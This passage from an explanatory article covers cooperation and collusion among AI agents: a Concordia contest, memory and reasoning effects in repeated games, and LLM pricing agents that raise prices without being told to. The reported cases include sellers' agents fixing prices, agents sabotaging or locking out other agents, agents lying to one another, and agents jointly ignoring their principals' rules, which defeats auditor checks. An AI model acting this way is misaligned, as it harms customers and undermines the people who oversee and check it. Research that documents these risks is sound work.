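All teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, so they competed on the software around it. This software could, for example, store memories or do calculations before the model chose an action. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored their agents on 14 new ones.

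In some tests, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group, and the rest were characters written by the organisers. These tests measured whether the agents could keep cooperating when they met stubborn or selfish characters. In other tests, the team's agent joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' characters and had to recognise and adopt the group's customs.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the worst possible score and 1 is the best. The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but low in most. Only five entries clearly outperformed a standard "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison.

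Before the contest, the organisers recorded which skills each scenario would require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where they had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the comparison agent in their skill at persuasion, while the worst were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some agents lost track of their task, acted selfishly or departed from the strategies their teams had programmed.

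The five best entries and the comparison agent then played one another. The entry that ranked first in the earlier tests came last, and the one that ranked fourth won. Small differences in these rankings can be due to chance, but the reversal suggests that success with one set of partners may not carry over to another.

Gemma 2 9B is long out of date, and it sometimes produced text unrelated to the scenario. Newer models would probably score higher. Several teams also told the organisers that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have designed their agents too closely around those.

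### Does reasoning make agents less cooperative?

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two 2025 papers found that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models, because they favour choices that are individually rational but harmful to the group. The papers are Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by reasoning*. Their findings contrast with Mythos 5's truces, which might suggest that agents become more cooperative as they get better at thinking problems through.

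The newer models in *CoopEval* almost always defected in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but this may simply mean that they understood the game. It would be more worrying if reasoning also undermined cooperation in repeated games, where cooperating can be in each agent's interest.

Liu and colleagues tested this with seven open models in the same four kinds of game as *CoopEval*, pairing or grouping copies of the same model for up to 500 rounds. The agents had instructions to seek the highest long-term reward and knew that there was a 99% chance of another round each time, far more than the 50% that grim trigger needs in the chip game. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table gives some of the cooperation rates for agents that reasoned before each move:

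| Model and game | No past rounds visible | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 47% | 99% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma** | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, public goods** | 0% | 73% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, public goods** | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, trust game** | 0% | 100% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
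| **Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, trust game** | 5% | 100% | 92% | 99% | 98% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, traveller's dilemma** | 26% | 98% | 50% | 62% | 8% |

Most agents cooperated little when they saw no past rounds, as expected, since they need to see at least one to repay cooperation. The decline with longer histories is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues count 18 of 28 combinations of model and game in which a longer history reduced cooperation. Every model became less cooperative in at least one of the four games, although five of the seven cooperated almost always in the prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw one round or 80.

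Liu and colleagues suggest that long memories reduce cooperation because agents keep seeing old defections. One defection provokes another, and an agent that sees the last 80 rounds still reads about both long after they happened. An agent that sees only the last two rounds soon sees only cooperation if both sides resume cooperating. Liu and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which very long memories also reduced cooperation among people.

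To check whether the problem was the content of the history or its length, they returned to the trust game with 80 visible rounds and replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. The text was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

Shortening one agent's memory may not help if its partner remembers everything. When agents that saw two rounds of history played agents that saw 80, the agents that saw more cooperated less. With Llama 4 Scout in the trust game, the gap was 28 percentage points, and the agent with the short memory kept cooperating even though its partner did not reciprocate. A firm that limited its purchasing agent's memory might make the agent easier to exploit.

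Liu and colleagues also examined the agents' written reasoning. With longer histories, words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer, while words such as "betray" and "risk" appeared about as often as before. They then trained one model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about later rounds, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game.

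This supports the idea that looking ahead protects cooperation, but 98% of the training examples ended with a cooperative move, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate whatever happened. Copies of such a model would do well together, but a partner that always defected could exploit them.

When agents in a further test had to give their moves without writing out their reasoning, cooperation usually declined less as the visible history grew. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game with 80 visible rounds, compared with 7% when it reasoned. This figure is not typical, because Liu and colleagues highlight the game with the largest difference for each model. But reasoning sometimes helped. Without it, Gemma 3 12B earned no more in the public goods game than it would have if every agent had defected, at all but one history length. With reasoning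 and at least two visible rounds, it contributed more than half the time.

Cooperation without reasoning can also be indiscriminate. When Llama 3.3 70B did not reason, it always contributed in the public goods game, even if it could not see past rounds and so could not know whether anyone else had contributed. When it reasoned without seeing any history, it almost never contributed, which lowered cooperation but also removed a habit that a selfish partner could exploit. Once it could see even one past round, it contributed every time with reasoning too.

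These results suggest that reasoning makes cooperation depend more on the situation. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models cooperated only when agents could post public messages. In long interactions, an agent may reason mainly about past defections and overlook what it could gain from future cooperation.

### Why the results differ

The agents behaved differently in these experiments partly because their instructions differed. An agent told to maximise its points in a game has little to interpret, but a request to translate a program has unstated limits, such as not locking colleagues out of their accounts. Anthropic compares this to a request to buy shoes, which implies a size and a budget that the customer may not mention. An agent that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma may therefore be following its instructions, while one that sabotages another agent's work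 is probably going against what the user wanted. A developer could try to prevent such sabotage by telling agents to stop and ask whenever they find someone else changing the same program.

The experiments also differed in their stakes and in what agents could do. In the staff market, a failed negotiation left both people with what they already had, and agents could offer, haggle or refuse. In the shared program, only one language could survive, and agents had enough control of the machine to shut one another out. None of these experiments raised the stakes while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether an agent that bargains politely over a $65 bicycle would do the same over a contract worth millions.

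Familiarity with a game may also affect whether models cooperate. People have written about the prisoner's dilemma for decades, so the training data of language models probably includes many descriptions of it and of strategies such as tit-for-tat. This could be why five models in the study by Liu and colleagues cooperated reliably in that game but not in all the others. But the games also differ in their payoffs and numbers of players, so familiarity is only one possible explanation. The Concordia teams' better results on the practice scenarios are another reason to be cautious about applying scores from well-known games to new situations.

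Communication can help agents discover a conflict and agree on how to handle it. The agents translating the program had to leave each other notes in shared files. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through by checking the system as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules for sharing.

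Agents that can talk may still fail to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so a whole group can adopt a bad idea without any agent arguing for it. Agents can also use communication against outsiders, as sellers did when they agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's pricing experiment.

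Agents with conflicting goals also have reasons to mislead one another. Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect lies by having an agent choose between routes using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the lies by comparing reports. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as that rate increased, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

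A different test required agents to trust one another. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

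Making agents generally more suspicious would help them in the first test and hurt them in the second. A purchasing agent faces both problems at once when a rival's agent warns it of a chip shortage. The warning may be false and intended to make the firm buy chips elsewhere at a higher price, but if it is true, ignoring it could stop the firm's production line.

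## When does cooperation between AI agents harm others?

The two washing-machine firms also sell to the public, and their agents could set the prices. Like the petrol stations' pricing, this decision fits the chip buyers' payoff table, with high prices counting as cooperation. Suppose customers lose 3 points if both firms charge high prices and nothing otherwise. Total welfare, including the customers', is then 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 if both firms charge high prices and 1 + 1 = 2 if both undercut.

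Moving from undercutting to high prices is a Pareto improvement if only the firms count. If the customers count too, it fails even the looser Kaldor-Hicks test, because the firms' combined gain of 2 is too small to compensate the customers for their loss of 3. If the customers lost only 1, high prices would raise total welfare but still leave the customers worse off.

Neither agent's payoffs include the customers' loss, so whatever sustains honest chip orders can also sustain high prices. Grim trigger, for example, works here under the same condition as in the chip game.

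### How prices rise without a message

Two of the best-known experiments on pricing agents use the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each round they set their prices at the same time. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is about 1.92. The market's demand formula gives these profits per round:

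| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge the competitive price** | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| **Both charge the monopoly price** | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| **A undercuts B** | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A gains about 7 in that round by undercutting. If the next round is a price war at the competitive price, A loses about 11, even if both firms then return to 1.92. An agent that expects this response will not change its price. The agents don't need to exchange messages, because each can see the other's price.

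When the two firms move from competitive to monopoly prices, they together earn about 23 more per round. Customers lose about 39 in consumer surplus, the difference between what the products are worth to them and what they pay. As in the simple game, the outsiders lose more than the firms gain.

Prices can also rise without any threat. Suppose firm A fixes its price at 1.64, whatever its rival does. If firm B learns its best reply, it will settle at about 1.55. Both prices are above the competitive level. A earns 23.7 and B earns 29.5, more than either would earn at the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), mentioned in Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture*, addresses this subject. Aaron Roth, a co-author, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that it is hard to work out what to rule out. A regulator could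 ban programs that retaliate, but it would be difficult to ban one that never changes its price.

### Algorithms that learn to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would learn to retaliate on their own. The programs used Q-learning, had no prior information about the market and could not communicate. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled.

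Prices usually ended somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Adding competitors weakened the effect, but it remained substantial with three or four firms.

The retaliation matters because high prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs restricted their output, which raised prices. The programs restricted it even more when they had no memory of past rounds. Programs without memory cannot punish anyone, so they may have failed to learn what was most profitable. A firm would soon replace software that made this mistake, but would have no reason to replace software that colluded well.

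Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices started to rise much earlier. 100,000 rounds would take 274 years at one price change a day, but about ten weeks at one a minute.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents built on GPT-4 in the same market and instructed each to maximise long-run profit. Each agent could see both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote down plans for its next turn. The instructions didn't suggest collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

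The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused prompt led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. A firm could easily choose that wording without intending to raise prices together with its rival.

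To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The agents' written plans therefore affected their prices, and the aim of avoiding price wars partly explains why prices stayed high.

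The agents also retaliated, though mildly. With the profit-focused prompt, an agent lowered its next price by about 0.01 when its rival's price was 0.10 lower. By a rough calculation, a firm that undercut the monopoly price once would gain about 7 and lose less than 3 to this response over all later rounds. A deliberate deep cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the ordinary price changes used to estimate this average. But when Fish and colleagues paired the two prompts, the agent with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more. The other agent's caution was costing its firm money, so this collusion may be less stable than the kind Calvano and colleagues found.

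Telling agents to care less about the future should make collusion harder, since the threat of a later price war then matters less. Fish and colleagues took the prompt that mentioned undercutting and added an instruction that early profit is better than late profit. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the instruction, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

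In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profit-focused prompt with GPT-5.2, which reasons before it answers. Its average price was 1.79 and its median 1.72, both still well above the competitive price of 1.47. Average profit was 27.2, a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

A careful shopkeeper might ask the model whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it said that it would not and that price fixing is illegal. According to Calvano and colleagues, competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, and nobody had made one in this case.

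### When sellers can talk

Sellers that can communicate reach agreement sooner. In a pricing experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents sold products with the same wholesale price, each seeking its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had opened the discussion by writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offering to coordinate how the sellers would divide the market.

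Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but it is much weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimum prices. Sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices under strong competition, and Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price.

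Models from other companies behave similarly. The LessWrong post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which an agent built on Grok 4 proposed setting a minimum price and having sellers take turns getting the highest bid. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude coordinated prices with rivals while running a simulated vending business.

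Collusion could be harder in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real firms use different models, private prompts and different information. Calvano and colleagues still found collusion when firms had different costs or faced different demand, and Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two agents had different prompts, but neither tested the full range of differences in a real market. Margins rose at German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, which suggests that collusion can occur under real conditions, although that software came before language-model agents.

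Agents can also restrict competition by means other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market between them without exchanging messages. It also cites work from 2026 in which an online platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Giving customers their own agents may therefore not be enough to protect them.

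A platform's design can affect collusion between sellers' pricing software even when people do the shopping. UW Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire* reports Xu, Lee and Tan's finding that platforms that recommend products to maximise revenue help sellers keep prices high, because expensive products stay visible to shoppers. Recommendations can also be designed to weaken collusion, so regulators could target them as well as the pricing software.

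### Rule-breaking, exclusion and threats

Agents have also jointly disregarded their own principals' rules, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which the AI evaluation organisation METR investigated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses the incident and concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. This matters when one agent checks another, such as an auditor checking a solver, because the check fails if the two cooperate.

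Dafoe and colleagues describe a wider problem of exclusion, in which a group's cooperation harms people outside it. For example, reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trade with one another, and a country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals. A group can cause this harm without its members breaking any agreement or deceiving one another, so tests of how well they cooperate would not reveal it.

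Abilities that help agents cooperate can also make their threats more credible. Suppose the two chip buyers already order honestly every month and get 2 points each. Firm A's agent demands half a point a month and threatens to pad all its orders if firm B refuses. B can ignore the demand if A is free to back down, because carrying out the threat would reduce A's own payoff from 2 to 1. But if A can bind itself in advance to carry out the threat, B does better by agreeing, which leaves it with 1.5 points, than by refusing, which leaves it with 1 point once both firms pad. The ability to commit, which can also make promises believable, lets A take half a point from B without increasing their combined payoff.

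Dafoe and colleagues find that the other abilities that support cooperation can also be used for harm. Understanding another agent's goals makes it easier to find both a fair deal and that agent's weak points. An agent that learns to send believable messages may also become better at lying, and knowing how to build institutions can help someone manipulate them.

### Which abilities should researchers develop?

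Despite these risks, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability usually make people better off. Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, and they expect the side effect of harm to outsiders to be smaller in many cases. Gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train harder remain evenly matched. They also argue that, historically, larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states, have tended to outperform smaller parasitic ones.

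The first two arguments depend heavily on how widely the abilities are shared. Customers who face two pricing agents have no comparable ability to offset the sellers' advantage. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the balance depends on the social context and leave the question open.

They therefore ask whether researchers could favour abilities that are more useful for mutual benefit than for coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages with no direct effect on payoffs, because an agent can ignore them if listening would not benefit it. Others are trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that verifies what an agent has observed, and norms against lying. They also suggest favouring commitments that every party must accept, such as contracts, over those that one side makes alone. Requiring every party's consent would have stopped firm A's threat, since firm B would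 never have agreed to it.

These choices protect the agents that take part better than they protect anyone else. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the sellers could send each other only non-binding messages over the private channel, and they acted on them because doing so was profitable. Everyone who signs a price-fixing contract also consents to it. An ability that favours cooperation over coercion can therefore be just as useful for collusion.

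Protecting outsiders may depend more on who can observe or block an agreement than on what the agents can do. A court can refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but a smart contract would make the payments anyway unless its designers had built in a check. A regulator could read sellers' messages to one another if their channels were open, but this would not help if the sellers coordinated through prices alone.

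Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that training can fully separate cooperation from coercion. Groups often learn to cooperate because they compete with other groups, so training that uses such competition may teach both. Cooperation also often relies on punishment. For example, an agent must be willing to retaliate if it is to help deter others from padding their chip orders. Once it has learned to do that, it has most of the skills it needs to punish a rival for cutting prices.
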